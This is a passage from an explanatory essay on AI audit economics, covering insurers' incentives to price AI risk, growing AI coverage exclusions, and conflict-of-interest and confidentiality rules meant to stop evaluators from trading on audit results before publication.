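An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect a developer and charge a careless one more. Insurance for directors and officers, which covers lawsuits against a company's leaders, offers some evidence of how insurers behave in practice. John Core found that Canadian companies with weaker governance paid higher premiums, so insurers could to some extent tell well-governed companies from badly governed ones. But Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, who interviewed people in the American industry, found insurers did little to monitor companies after selling them a policy.

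Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reports that many insurers appear to be preparing to exclude AI from their policies. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, quotes Erin Kenneally, who says that insurers are removing AI coverage faster than they are adding it. Her company sells evidence that underwriters could use to price AI risk, so she benefits if insurers think they lack it. Freedman and Hadfield say that insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic risk. Better audits could help provide one.

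Audits can't solve the problem of scale. In the earlier example, a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 trillion disaster. Suppose an insurer agrees to pay up to $500 million of the damage.

expected insurance payment = 1% × $500 million = $5 million a year

Halving the risk would save the insurer $2.5 million a year, so even a generous discount couldn't pay for $1 billion of safeguards. Insurers are better placed to judge smaller, more frequent failures, such as a customer-service model that gives wrong refunds. Even then, investors would learn little unless developers published their premiums. Sellers reports that Anthropic's insurance for its directors and officers has become more expensive, but insurers may be worried about shareholder lawsuits rather than Claude.

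### Trading on an audit before it comes out

The more investors care about audits, the more they would pay to learn the results early. If a bad report would lower a share price by 5%, an auditor who secretly shorted $1 million of shares could make about $50,000 in a week. Insider trading law generally forbids this when the auditor has agreed to keep the information confidential. A bet can also distort the audit, because an auditor who has shorted the shares profits from an alarming conclusion, and one who owns them profits from a reassuring one.

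A leak can ruin an audit even when the findings are right. Scott London, the partner who led KPMG's audits of Herbalife, gave a friend confidential information about the company, and the friend traded on it. When this came out in 2013, KPMG resigned and withdrew its reports on three years of Herbalife's accounts. Another firm had to audit those years again and found no significant errors.

AI evaluators have begun to write rules on conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars staff with a financial interest in a company from helping to evaluate it, and prohibits fees that depend on the result. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier developers and discloses any conflicts it can't resolve. The ban doesn't cover investors, and METR's donors include people from Jane Street, a trading firm that invested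 in Anthropic in 2025. These donors may have no influence on METR's work.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality meant to prevent leaks by limiting how many people know sensitive information. These limits make early trading harder, but they can't stop someone who needs the information for the audit from trading on it.

Anthropic has a rule that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, it also pays Accenture to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. An Accenture evaluator with no Anthropic shares could still worry about losing a very large client.

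A rule against owning shares doesn't cover short positions or bets on other companies. An evaluator who found a serious flaw in OpenAI's next model couldn't easily short OpenAI, but could buy shares in a rival. Evaluators should therefore have to avoid betting for or against the audited company, its main competitors and its largest suppliers until the report is public. Everyone should receive the report at the same time.

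Such a rule would need exceptions for broad index funds, which hold many of these companies. Former employees are a harder case, because Brundage and colleagues point out that they often can't sell shares in a private company at short notice. Former employees of Anthropic will be able to sell as the lock-ups end, but most of those who left OpenAI still have to wait for the company to arrange a sale.
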